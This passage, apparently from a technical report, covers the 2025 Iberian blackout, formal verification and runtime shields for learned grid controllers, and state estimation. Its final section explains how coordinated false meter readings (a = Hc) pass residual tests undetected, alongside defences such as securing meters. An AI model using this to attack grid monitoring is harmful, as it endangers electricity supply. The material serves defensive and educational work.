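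where Vₛ is the voltage at the sending end, Vᵣ the voltage at the receiving end, δ the angle between them and x the line's reactance. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, uses this formula to explain why reactive power travels badly. In the three-bus example, suppose B holds 1.0 per unit and the voltage at C may fall no lower than 0.95. If line B–C carries no active power, it can deliver 47.5 MVAr to C. A line twice as long has twice the reactance and can deliver only half as much. If B–C also carries 240 MW, the angle widens and only 17 MVAr arrives. A town that needs more must get it from equipment nearby.

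### A dispatch that passes the DC check

In the N-1 secure dispatch from earlier, A supplies 150 MW and B supplies 90 MW. Suppose the town at C has a power factor of 0.9 lagging. The power factor is active power divided by total capacity used, and "lagging" means that the load absorbs reactive power. The town therefore draws 116 MVAr of reactive power along with its 240 MW of active power, and together these use 267 MVA of capacity. With every line in service and A and B both at 1.0 per unit, the voltage at C is about 0.93 per unit.

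Now line A–C fails. In the DC model, A–B carries 150 MW and B–C carries 240 MW, both within their limits, so the dispatch passes. In the AC model, all the reactive power must also reach C through B–C. Eliminating the angle from the two power flow equations, with B at 1.0 per unit, gives

V⁴ + (2xQ − 1)V² + x²(P² + Q²) = 0

where V is the voltage at C. With P = 2.4, Q = 1.162 and x = 0.1, the solutions are 0.81 and 0.33 per unit. A grid normally settles at the higher one, but even 0.81 is far below the usual limit of 0.9. A proof in the DC model would have approved this dispatch, because that model fixes every voltage at 1.0.

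The line makes the shortage worse by absorbing 108 MVAr, so B has to send 224 MVAr for 116 to arrive. If equipment at C supplied 59 MVAr, the voltage there would rise to 0.9 and B would have to send only 133 MVAr.

If demand at C grows at the same power factor, voltage falls faster and faster:

| Demand at C (MW) | Voltage at C (per unit) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.86 |
| 240 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 0.69 |
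| 313 (maximum) | 0.59 |

At about 313 MW the two solutions merge, and above that the equations have no solution, so the line cannot deliver more, however much A and B generate. Automatic equipment can push a grid past this limit. When voltage drops, transformers that feed local networks adjust their ratio to restore the voltage customers receive. Demand then recovers, the line has to carry more current, and the voltage on the transmission side drops again.

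### When lines carry too little

The opposite danger, high voltage, comes from a line's own capacitance, which produces reactive power. This output depends on voltage and hardly changes during the day, while the amount the line absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose B–C produces 40 MVAr. At 240 MW and nominal voltage it absorbs about 58 MVAr, so it takes a net 18 MVAr from the grid. At 100 MW it absorbs only 10 MVAr and adds a net 30 MVAr to the grid, which raises the voltage. According to Bialek, operators often switch off some lines at night so that the others carry more power.

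If voltage rises too far, relays disconnect power stations to protect their equipment. A disconnected station stops absorbing any reactive power it was absorbing, and the lines that carried its output carry less power. Both effects raise the voltage at nearby stations, whose relays may then disconnect them too.

Spain's rules made this more likely. Its wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed depended on their output, not on the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid loses about 100 MVAr of absorption, even if voltage is already high.

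### The half-hour before the collapse

A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. On the day of the blackout, wind and solar supplied about 70 per cent of Spain's generation, and the country was exporting about 5 GW. Only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage support, fewer than usual. Few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants are. The operator, Red Eléctrica, had called up another station, but it did not connect in time.

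Two oscillations preceded the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage swung at 0.63 Hz because of the controls of an inverter-based plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe at about 0.2 Hz, a pattern that European operators know well.

Operators damped both oscillations, but most of their measures raised the voltage. They reconnected ten lines, which added capacitance and reduced the load on each line. They cut exports to France, which reduced the load further. They also switched off shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage had dipped during the oscillations. They set the direct-current link to France to constant power, so it kept exporting when Spain later ran short of power.

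By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and voltage was below 420,000 volts (420 kV), within Spain's limit of 435 kV. The table combines times and sizes from ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
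| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar trips | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
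| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, and the plants behind it had been absorbing 165 MVAr. Transmission voltage in Spain stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18. By then, the last three generation losses in the table had removed 2,010 MW.

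As generation disappeared, frequency fell, and relays disconnected customers as designed. This could not stop the collapse, because high voltage was driving it. The disconnections raised the voltage further, since those customers had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines, but investigators found that blocking the relays would not have saved the grid. More inertia would not have saved it either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values".

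According to Digital Substation, Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively. Portugal's grid was restored shortly after midnight and Spain's transmission system at about four in the morning.

### The dispute over responsibility

The Spanish government and Red Eléctrica published separate reports on the blackout in June 2025. Both named conventional generators' failure to control voltage as the primary cause, according to Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*. The government's investigators also found that some plants had disconnected before transmission voltage passed its limit, Balkan Green Energy News reports. The investigators' slides, *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*, trace the unstable voltage back to the days before the blackout.

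Red Eléctrica maintains that it "did not fail". In its statement on the panel's report, Red Eléctrica (2026) argues that the grid met the N-1 rule and that at least nine generating plants then disconnected wrongly, which made the event N-9. It adds that panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which the blackout did not happen when the conventional generators absorbed more reactive power.

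The simulations are good evidence about the physics, but the N-9 argument is weaker because the nine disconnections were not independent. High voltage linked many of them, and each one made the next more likely. They could form a single contingency under a specification that counts a fault together with everything it triggers. The 2019 British power cut showed that such a specification is necessary. Red Eléctrica can fairly reply that it could not have predicted this chain if plants had not set their relays as the rules required.

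Its chair, Beatriz Corredor, also told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had run the grid up to 300 times with a similar number of stations controlling voltage. Even if those were 300 independent days without a blackout, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was below about 1 per cent a day. If the company ran the grid this way every day, a risk just under 1 per cent would still mean three or four blackouts a year.

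The energy regulator, the CNMC, disagrees about the schedule. According to Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026), it opened a "very serious" case against Red Eléctrica in April 2026, partly over how the company had scheduled power stations, and the fine could be up to €60 million. By May it had opened 66 cases, some about conduct on other days. It says that no case in itself attributes the blackout to a company.

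Red Eléctrica and the regulator, the CNMC, also blame each other for poor supervision. El Periódico's *Competencia reprocha a Red Eléctrica no haberle avisado antes del apagón* (2026) reports Corredor's complaint that the CNMC failed to catch generators that broke the voltage rules and did not update those rules, despite knowing since at least 2020 that they were obsolete. The CNMC's energy director answered that Red Eléctrica should have reported the breaches.

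The panel's remit excluded liability, so it does not settle the matter. It found that the reactive output of several conventional generators matched the required value less than 75 per cent of the time, but it did not rule that they had broken the law. Its list of causes also includes manually operated reactors and Spain's unusually wide voltage range, neither of which was due to the generators. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the CNMC was preparing its first penalties, for minor breaches. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's case until last.

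### Recommendations and new rules

The panel's main recommendations on voltage are technically modest:

- Generators should respond to voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor.
- Reactors should switch automatically, as about half of them can in France.
- Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other European countries do. Some Spanish generators may disconnect at 435 kV, so operating up to that level leaves no margin.
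- Grid operators should check the relay settings of power plants, and small solar units should be able to ride through brief spikes in voltage.
- Emergency defences should react to fast changes in voltage as well as to frequency.

The recommendations are voluntary, but Spain had already acted on the most important one. In July 2025 it revised operating procedure 7.4, which dated from 2000, to let renewable plants control voltage, and Red Eléctrica began authorising plants to do so that October. Portugal already required plants above 1 MW to control voltage, and it had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought down the Portuguese grid.

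Restoration remains a weak point. The panel wants the stations that restart the grid after a blackout to undergo realistic tests every three years, because several restart attempts failed in 2025. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the CNMC's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process.

### What Dalrymple supposed

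Dalrymple's essay, which came out before any of these reports, cited experts at Spain's national grid, who thought that fluctuating renewable output followed by synchronisation problems had probably caused the blackout. He suggested that AI could help by choosing better times to charge and discharge batteries, and by making renewable plants deliver power without disturbing the grid's frequency.

This was partly right. The rapid fall in renewable output contributed to the rise in voltage, and the grid did lose synchronism. But that loss came after the cascade had begun, and frequency was not the original problem. Batteries could have helped if their inverters had controlled voltage, which is different from charging at the right time. His example of a safety requirement, never to let voltage drop below a set level, would also have failed to cover this case, because voltage went too high.

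The panel found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, so the grid needed something faster than people. However, automatic reactors and ordinary voltage control at solar plants are fast, and neither needs AI.

### What a verified controller would have needed

The DC model would have been useless here because it omits reactive power. An AC power flow model would have shown that reconnecting lines and cutting exports raises voltage, but not which relays would trip before other equipment could respond. A controller would have needed a model of the seconds after each event, including relays, their delays, and how each plant's reactive power changes with its output.

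Albustami and Taha have built a model of this kind. For each possible event, they calculate how far voltage rises at each relay and divide the rise by the relay's remaining margin. If the result is below 1, the event does not trigger the relay in their model. The relay often measures voltage behind a transformer, where it may be higher relative to nominal than on the transmission grid. Suppose the transformer raises the per-unit voltage by a factor of 1/0.95 and the relay trips at 1.10. It then trips when transmission voltage reaches 1.045 per unit, or 418 kV. If transmission voltage is 412 kV, the remaining margin is 6 kV. An event that would add 8 kV gives a ratio of 8/6, or 1.33, so the plant disconnects even though transmission voltage is still below Spain's 435 kV limit.

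In the paper's simulations, which included a 2,000-bus grid that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, no plant that the method classified as safe tripped within the period studied. This is encouraging, but the grids were invented, and the method relies on a linear approximation for much of the response.

The specification would also have had to change, because N-1 and the 435 kV limit were both satisfied at 12:32. It would have had to require that voltage at every relay stay below that relay's setting after any listed event and all the disconnections that followed. The list would have had to include the operators' own actions and ordinary changes, such as a 500 MW fall in solar output. The specification would also have had to cover oscillations, because a monitor that blocked anything that raised voltage could have prevented operators from damping them.

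Red Eléctrica had part of the necessary model, and by June 2025 it had simulated how extra absorption would have prevented the blackout. It lacked much of the data:

| Information needed | What was available |
|---|---|
| Relay settings at each plant | The required settings, from which many plants had departed |
| Voltage at each relay | Often no live measurement in the control room |
| Behaviour of solar units below 1 MW | Almost no monitoring |
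| Reactive output of conventional stations | Measurements, but the operator calculated the required values only afterwards |

The investigators could not fill every gap in the record of the blackout. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes them as saying that some plant owners had no fault records and that poorly synchronised clocks made the exact order of events hard to establish.

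The last row of the table describes the best opportunity for a runtime check. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that its daily schedule always assumed that every generator would meet its obligations. A monitor that compared generators' actual reactive output with those obligations could have shown during the morning that the assumption was false, but it would have needed to warn operators early enough for them to start another power station or reconnect reactors. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and even a perfect proof a minute later would not have let the controller switch on the rest any faster.

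For the other gaps, a verifier could have assumed the worst case. Albustami and Taha's method does this: it does not certify a plant when its data are too uncertain. With so many unknown settings, though, such a verifier might have withheld certification on many ordinary days, and the operator would have had to run more conventional stations each time, which is expensive. The CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's performance payment for 2025 by 84 per cent, partly because the operator had used much more gas generation to stabilise the grid that year, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026).

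## Proving that grid dynamics and learned controllers stay within limits

In the Iberian blackout, each disconnection made the next more likely, and no operator could have simulated every possible sequence in advance. A verifier needs methods that cover all sequences at once. Four such methods analyse the grid's physical behaviour, and others analyse neural networks that might help control it.

### Enclosing every trajectory

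A reachable set contains every state a system could be in at a given time, from any allowed starting point and under any allowed disturbance. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so a verifier computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set stays within the limits, so does the system.

In the toy frequency example, each second's deviation is at most 0.8 times the previous second's, plus 0.03 Hz. A deviation that starts within 0.2 Hz is therefore within 0.19 Hz after one second, 0.182 Hz after two and 0.176 Hz after three, and the bound approaches 0.15 Hz. The ranges within these bounds form a reachable tube over time.

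With several variables, the shape of the enclosure affects how much it overestimates the set of possible states. When two variables oscillate, this set rotates. If the verifier encloses it in an upright square, the square turns by 45 degrees in an eighth of a cycle, and the smallest upright square around it is then 1.41 times as wide. If the verifier draws a new upright square at each of the eight steps in a cycle, the enclosure becomes 16 times as wide, even though the true set has not grown.

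More flexible shapes fit better but take more computation, and the amount can grow very quickly with the number of variables. A method that divides each variable into 100 values must check 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Each generator adds at least two variables, its angle and its speed.

One way to reduce the computation required is to split the network into parts and analyse each separately, as Matthias Althoff did in *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems Using Reachable Sets* (2014). *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026) describes similar work in two dissertations, one of which also uses reachable sets to help design controllers. *Dynamic Polytopic Template Approach to Robust Transient Stability Assessment* (2017) uses reachability analysis to assess whether generators stay synchronised after a fault.

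Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*, argue that earlier methods either cover too short a period or use shapes that are too expensive for large networks. They separate a linear grid model into independent patterns of motion. They enclose the patterns that don't oscillate in intervals and each oscillating pair of variables in a circle, which looks the same however far it turns. If r₁ is the largest initial deviation, r₂ the strongest push from disturbances and a the rate of damping, the circle's radius after t seconds is

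r₁e⁻ᵃᵗ + r₂(1 − e⁻ᵃᵗ)/a

The test used a 39-bus network with five conventional generators and five inverters, four of them grid-forming. Demand rose suddenly by 180 to 220 MW at one bus and by 135 to 165 MW at another. Computing a tube for all six seconds took 0.096 seconds. Thirty electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations took 384 seconds and stayed mostly inside the tube, but the simulated frequency at the grid-following inverter left it for about a tenth of a second.

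This is consistent with the proof, which covers only the linear model. That model omits the fast circuit the inverter uses to track the grid's voltage wave. It also uses the DC approximation, so it could not have represented the voltage rise that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, much like an energy, that never increases as the system moves. If the system starts inside a region with a number lower than any on the region's boundary, it can't leave, and we can know this without calculating its path.

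Consider a generator that sends 500 MW to a strong grid through one line of the three-bus example. Let δ be the angle across the line, ω the rate at which δ changes, and M the generator's inertia constant. In per unit, the power it receives from its turbine is P = 5 and the most the line can carry is K = 10. The swing equation is

M dω/dt = P − K sin δ − Dω

where D represents damping. The generator normally rests at δ₀ = 30°. A suitable function is

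V = ½Mω² − P(δ − δ₀) − K(cos δ − cos δ₀)

The first term is kinetic energy, and the other two act as potential energy. Differentiating V and substituting the swing equation gives dV/dt = −Dω², so V never increases. The potential energy peaks at 150°, where it is 6.85. A generator that starts between the resting point and this peak with V below 6.85 can never pass the peak.

Suppose a short circuit stops the generator from exporting power, so it speeds up. If its rotor stores 3 GVA·s and protection clears the fault after 0.1 seconds, the angle has reached 37.5° and V is 0.73, so the generator will stay in step. The certificate proves this for any fault cleared within 0.257 seconds. If the fault is cleared after 0.3 seconds, V is about 10, and the function can't prove whether the generator will stay in step.

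Nobody has a general formula for a Lyapunov function for a large network with line losses and inverter controls, so engineers have to search for one. They often try polynomials, but a degree-four polynomial has up to 1,001 terms in 10 variables and 135,751 in 40. Another approach is to construct a family of Lyapunov functions, since one may certify a state that another misses.

### Barrier certificates

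A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters a forbidden region, but not that it settles down. It is a function B that is at most zero at every allowed starting state, is positive throughout the forbidden region, and never increases along any trajectory. B therefore stays at or below zero, so the system can never reach the forbidden region.

Suppose frequency f must stay above 49.2 Hz and is falling at r Hz per second. Automatic response can reduce r by k = 0.4 Hz/s every second, which takes an extra 1,920 MW each second if inertia is 120 GVA·s. Like a car that needs room to brake, frequency will fall by another r²/2k before it stops. The barrier is

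B = r²/2k − (f − 49.2)

When response increases at its full rate, the first term falls as fast as the remaining room shrinks, so B stays constant. If frequency is 49.5 Hz and falling at 0.4 Hz/s, B is −0.1 and the grid is safe. If it is falling at 0.6 Hz/s instead, B is +0.15. Frequency is still within its limit, but it will fall to 49.05 Hz, below the limit, even if response increases at its full rate.

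This leads directly to a runtime check. An AI system may take any action while B is below zero, but the monitor orders full response as soon as B reaches zero. The guarantee assumes that the operator holds enough response to keep the grid within its limits.

### When relays trip

Lyapunov functions and barriers are easiest to use when the same equations apply throughout, but the equations change when a relay trips. A hybrid automaton represents this as a set of modes, each with its own equations, and conditions for jumping between them. Modeling a relay that waits before tripping also requires a clock variable.

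A verifier for a hybrid automaton computes the reachable set in the first mode until part of it meets a jump condition, then follows that part into the new mode while still following the rest in the old one. For example, if a fault removes 500 to 700 MW from a grid with 120 GVA·s of inertia, frequency initially falls at 0.104 to 0.146 Hz/s. Small generators producing 126 MW have relays set at 0.125 Hz/s, the rate caused by a 600 MW loss. An original loss below 600 MW has no further effect, but one above 600 MW makes the relays disconnect these generators, which raises the total loss to 726 to 826 MW and the rate to 0.151 to 0.172 Hz/s. The next relays are set at 0.2 Hz/s, so the cascade stops there.

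Twenty independent relays have about a million possible combinations of tripped and untripped, although the grid may never reach many of them. Researchers have therefore often applied reachability analysis to single devices or control actions. *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025) cites a reachability study of whether wind turbines can ride through a voltage dip, and *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (2020) cites one on control after a fault.

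### Bounds and branching for neural networks

A neural network that chooses the dispatch needs its own proof. Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a wind farm at A produces w, between 100 and 140 MW, and a tiny learned controller sets A's total output to

ReLU(w + 20) − ReLU(w − 130)

The N-1 rule limits A to 150 MW. The simplest check calculates an interval for each term separately. The first term lies between 120 and 160 and the second between 0 and 10, so the check bounds the output at 160 MW and fails. But the output can't reach 160 MW, because the first term is 160 only when w is 140, and the second term is then 10.

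Branching removes this error. If w is at most 130, the second term is zero and the output is w + 20, which is at most 150. If w is above 130, both terms are active and the output is (w + 20) − (w − 130), which is always 150. The true maximum is 150 MW, so the controller passes. The verifier has to subtract the formulas themselves, because subtracting their intervals would still give an upper bound of 160 MW when w is above 130.

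Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. ReLU(z) is never less than αz for any α between 0 and 1, so the output is at most w + 20 − α(w − 130). Over the whole range of w, this is at most 160 − 10α, so raising α from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from 160 to 150 without any split. The verifier CROWN uses straight-line bounds of this kind, and its later versions adjust the slopes and add branching.

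Verification is difficult because each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with 150 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁵⁰ cases. A good verifier discards most of these cases in large groups, as solvers do in unit commitment.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced these methods to power systems. It used networks that classified dispatches as secure or insecure, and represented each ReLU with a binary variable so that a mixed-integer solver could check the whole network. On a 162-bus system, the solver found no answer for an ordinary network within 50 minutes. After the network was retrained with 80 per cent of its weights set to zero, the solver finished in 22 seconds.

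The solver also found inputs that the classifier would mislabel after a small change. Adding 1,152 of these to the training data for a 9-bus system raised accuracy on new cases from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent. However, proving how a classifier labels a region doesn't prove that the labels are right. For one of the 9-bus networks, the region it provably labelled as secure was slightly larger than the region that was actually secure.

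### Worst cases in learned optimal power flow

Neural networks can also replace the optimiser and predict the cheapest dispatch directly from demand. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated the exact worst violations of such networks under the DC model, with each load free to vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. They compared these with the worst violations among 100,000 sampled cases:

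| Network | Worst line overload in samples | True worst line overload | Worst generator violation in samples | True worst generator violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0 MW | 0 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW |
| 118 buses | 16 MW | 511 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 300 buses | 693 MW | 3,449 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

The proof took less than five minutes on average on a laptop. The 118-bus result is strong evidence against relying on samples, even very many, when a rare failure could be serious.

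The worst cases were at the edges of the range of demand. On three of the networks, narrowing each load's range by eight percentage points at both ends cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. An operator could therefore train a network on a wide range of demand and use it only when a runtime check confirms that demand is within a narrower range. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, reduced the worst cases by building the grid's equations into training.

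Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved to the AC equations and grids of up to 793 buses. They included a worst-case bound from CROWN in the training objective, so the network learned to reduce both its certified violations and its average error. Their "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which a verifier can calculate everything else. The table shows this network's largest violations on the 793-bus system, in per unit.

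| Limit | Worst in 5,000 tests, new training | Certified bound, ordinary training | Certified bound, new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Bus voltage | 0.05 | 53 | 0.35 |

The improvement is very large, but the bounds are still too weak for a control room. Voltages normally have to stay between about 0.9 and 1.1 per unit, so a possible violation of 0.35 is larger than the whole permitted range. The true worst case may be much smaller, because the verifier had to stop after 300 seconds and report the best bound it had. On the 57-bus system, the verifier proved that the new network never overloads a line.

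The voltage network's predicted voltages also imply a demand at each bus that may differ from the real demand. On the 793-bus system with the new training, individual loads matched to only about 85 per cent for active power and 72 per cent for reactive power. The proof therefore covers a predicted state that would not exactly match the state of the real grid.

Giraud and colleagues also trained a "power" network, which predicts only generator settings. An ordinary power flow solver then computes the voltages. This describes the grid more faithfully than the voltage network does, because power balances at every bus, but less of it can be verified. CROWN can't analyze the solver's repeated steps, so the certificate covers the generator settings but not the line flows.

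### Rejecting or correcting an action

A runtime check can also correct an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, instead of rejecting it and switching to the backup. If an AI system proposes 163 MW at A in the three-bus example, the monitor can replace this with 150 MW. The small ReLU controller above already does this, because its formula equals the smaller of w + 20 and 150.

Giraud and colleagues point out that a generator's setting can be corrected in this way, but nobody can directly set the voltage or flow elsewhere on the grid. A correction also has to account for the whole dispatch, because changing one generator's output means another must make up the difference. In 18 of 35 tests by Venzke and colleagues, the worst generator violation was at the unit that balances supply and demand after the neural network has set the others.

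*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) identifies the limited integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring as a recurring gap in power systems and three other engineering fields.

### A safety shield on Grid2Op

Grid2Op simulates a transmission grid that a program operates step by step. Researchers use it to train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) combines a learned high-level policy with a "shield". The policy chooses between disconnecting a line and doing nothing. The shield simulates the choice one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit.

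Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid and compared the full design with simpler ones. The first three rows below come from 20 episodes on that grid with a forced line outage. The rest come from a larger grid not used in training. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and a loading above 1 is an overload.

| Grid | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
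|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | Simple policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14-bus | Simple policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14-bus | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger | Simple policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger | Hierarchy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the 14-bus grid, the full design was clearly better after an outage. The results on the larger grid provide little evidence about the shield's effect, because the simple policy without a shield also survived every episode, with almost the same peak loading. Malik's description of the larger grid is also inconsistent. It gives 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but a connected grid with 118 buses needs at least 117 lines.

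The shield's forward simulation does not prove that the grid will stay within limits. With the simple policy, lines were still overloaded even though the shield was active throughout, with an average peak loading of 1.14. Doing nothing is not a safe fallback if an outage has already overloaded a line. An action can also pass a one-step check and leave no safe choice at the next step, just as 49.5 Hz would pass a check of frequency alone even if the frequency were falling too fast to stop. To turn the shield into a guarantee, Malik would have to show that from every state it allows, some available action leads to another allowed state, whatever the disturbance. The shield also checks only the grid as it stands, so it could allow a disconnection that leaves the grid unable to survive the next fault.

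### Proofs, statistics and simulations

A proof covers every case in a stated model, a statistical bound gives a maximum failure rate, at a chosen confidence level, for cases drawn from a stated distribution, and a simulation test covers only the cases that someone ran. These methods can give very different results for the same neural network. On the 793-bus system, Giraud and colleagues' neural network kept every generator's output within its limits in all 5,000 test cases. If future demand follows the same distribution, this gives 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in less than 0.06 per cent of cases. But the proof guarantees only that no violation exceeds 4.11 per unit, or 411 MW on a 100 MVA base.

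Malik's results come from simulation tests. Twenty successful episodes out of 20 would at best support a statistical claim that the full design fails in fewer than 14 per cent of similar outages.

The largest systems in these studies depend on what the evidence has to show:

| Evidence | Largest system | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that enclosed trajectories contain every outcome, in a linear model | 39 buses | Ajeyemi and colleagues |
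| Proof of how a network classifies a region of dispatches | 162 buses | Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis |
| Exact worst violation of a learned dispatch, DC model | 300 buses | Venzke and colleagues |
| Upper bound on the worst violation, AC model | 793 buses | Giraud and colleagues |
| Proof of no line overloads in the predicted state, AC model | 57 buses | Giraud and colleagues |
| Statistical bound on generator violations, calculated from the test results | 793 buses | Giraud and colleagues |
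| Simulation test of a learned controller with a shield | 59 lines | Malik |

The proof about dynamics does not include a learned controller, and the proofs about learned dispatch assume the grid has already settled. A guarantee for an AI system that balances the grid would have to cover the dynamics and the learned controller together. It would also have to hold for a network like Britain's, whose models may have 1,000 nodes or more.

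## How far grid models match the real grid

A proof about a grid model holds for the real grid only if the model has the right starting state, equations and parameters. Control rooms recompute the starting state every few minutes, but errors in the equations and parameters can go unnoticed for years, until a large fault exposes them.

### Estimating the present state

Meters across the network report voltages, line flows and power, each with some error. A state estimator finds the voltages and angles that fit all the readings best. The standard method, weighted least squares, chooses the state x that minimises

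J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))²/σᵢ²

where zᵢ is reading i, hᵢ(x) is the value that the power flow equations give for it in state x, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that meter's error. Under the DC model, h(x) is simply a matrix H times x, and the best estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/σᵢ², so accurate meters count for more. The differences that remain, r = z − Hx̂, are the residuals.

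In the three-bus example, the secure dispatch puts 130 MW on A–C, 110 MW on B–C and 20 MW on A–B. The state consists of two unknowns, the angles at A and B relative to C. Under the DC model, the flow on A–C must equal the sum of the flows on A–B and B–C. Suppose each line has a meter and the one on A–C wrongly reads 160 MW, so that the readings conflict by 30 MW. If the meters are equally accurate, the estimated flows are 150, 120 and 30 MW, which leaves a residual of 10 MW on every line, so the operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault.

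A residual test checks whether a conflict is too large to be ordinary noise. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 5 MW, J is 3 × (10/5)² = 12. With three readings and two unknowns, noise alone pushes J above 6.6 only 1 per cent of the time, so a test with a threshold of 6.6 raises an alarm. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes this practice of setting the threshold by the acceptable rate of false alarms. With this threshold, an estimator that runs every five minutes would give about three false alarms a day. It would also usually miss a 20 MW error on one meter, because the readings have to conflict by more than 22 MW to trigger an alarm.

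More meters help locate errors. If a meter on the generator at A correctly reads 150 MW, the fit leaves residuals of 20 MW on A–C, 10 MW each on B–C and the generator, and zero on A–B. Operators normally divide each residual by its expected standard deviation and suspect the meter with the largest result, which here is A–C.

Errors are harder to detect with fewer meters. A network is observable if its readings determine every unknown, which under the DC model means that the columns of H are linearly independent. Meters on two of the three lines are enough to make the example observable, but the estimator can then fit any two readings perfectly, so the residuals are always zero and reveal no errors. On a larger network, some readings may have plenty of others to check them while some have almost none. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local network with many solar plants,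 where only about 1 per cent of an error in a typical plant's active power reading appeared in that reading's residual.

### False readings that agree

If the meter on A–B also reads 50 MW instead of 20, the conflict disappears, because 50 + 110 = 160. The estimator returns flows that the grid could have, and every residual is zero, but its angle at A is 0.03 radians too large.

Liu, Ning and Reiter published the general condition in 2009. If someone adds errors a to the readings, the residuals do not change when

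a = Hc

for some vector c. The estimate simply moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) is the same as z − Hx̂. In the example, c is 0.03 radians at A and zero at B. Random faults in meters rarely follow such a pattern, and *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) notes that the usual tests would probably catch unstructured errors.

An attacker would need to know H, which depends on the lines in service and their reactances, and to control every reading that has to change. Keeping H secret is a weak defence, because researchers have studied how attackers might learn it from measurement data.

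A stronger defence is to secure some of the meters. If the secured meters alone make the network observable, no false data can change the estimate without creating a conflict. Two secured line meters would achieve this in the example. Securing enough meters on a large grid may cost too much, so *Graphical Methods* looks for the cheapest set that protects a chosen part of the state. Operators can also check the reported flows against separate evidence. The false flows imply that A is producing 210 MW, which a trusted meter on the generator would contradict. Xia also lists active defences, such as slightly changing the electrical properties of lines so that an attacker's knowledge of H goes out of date.

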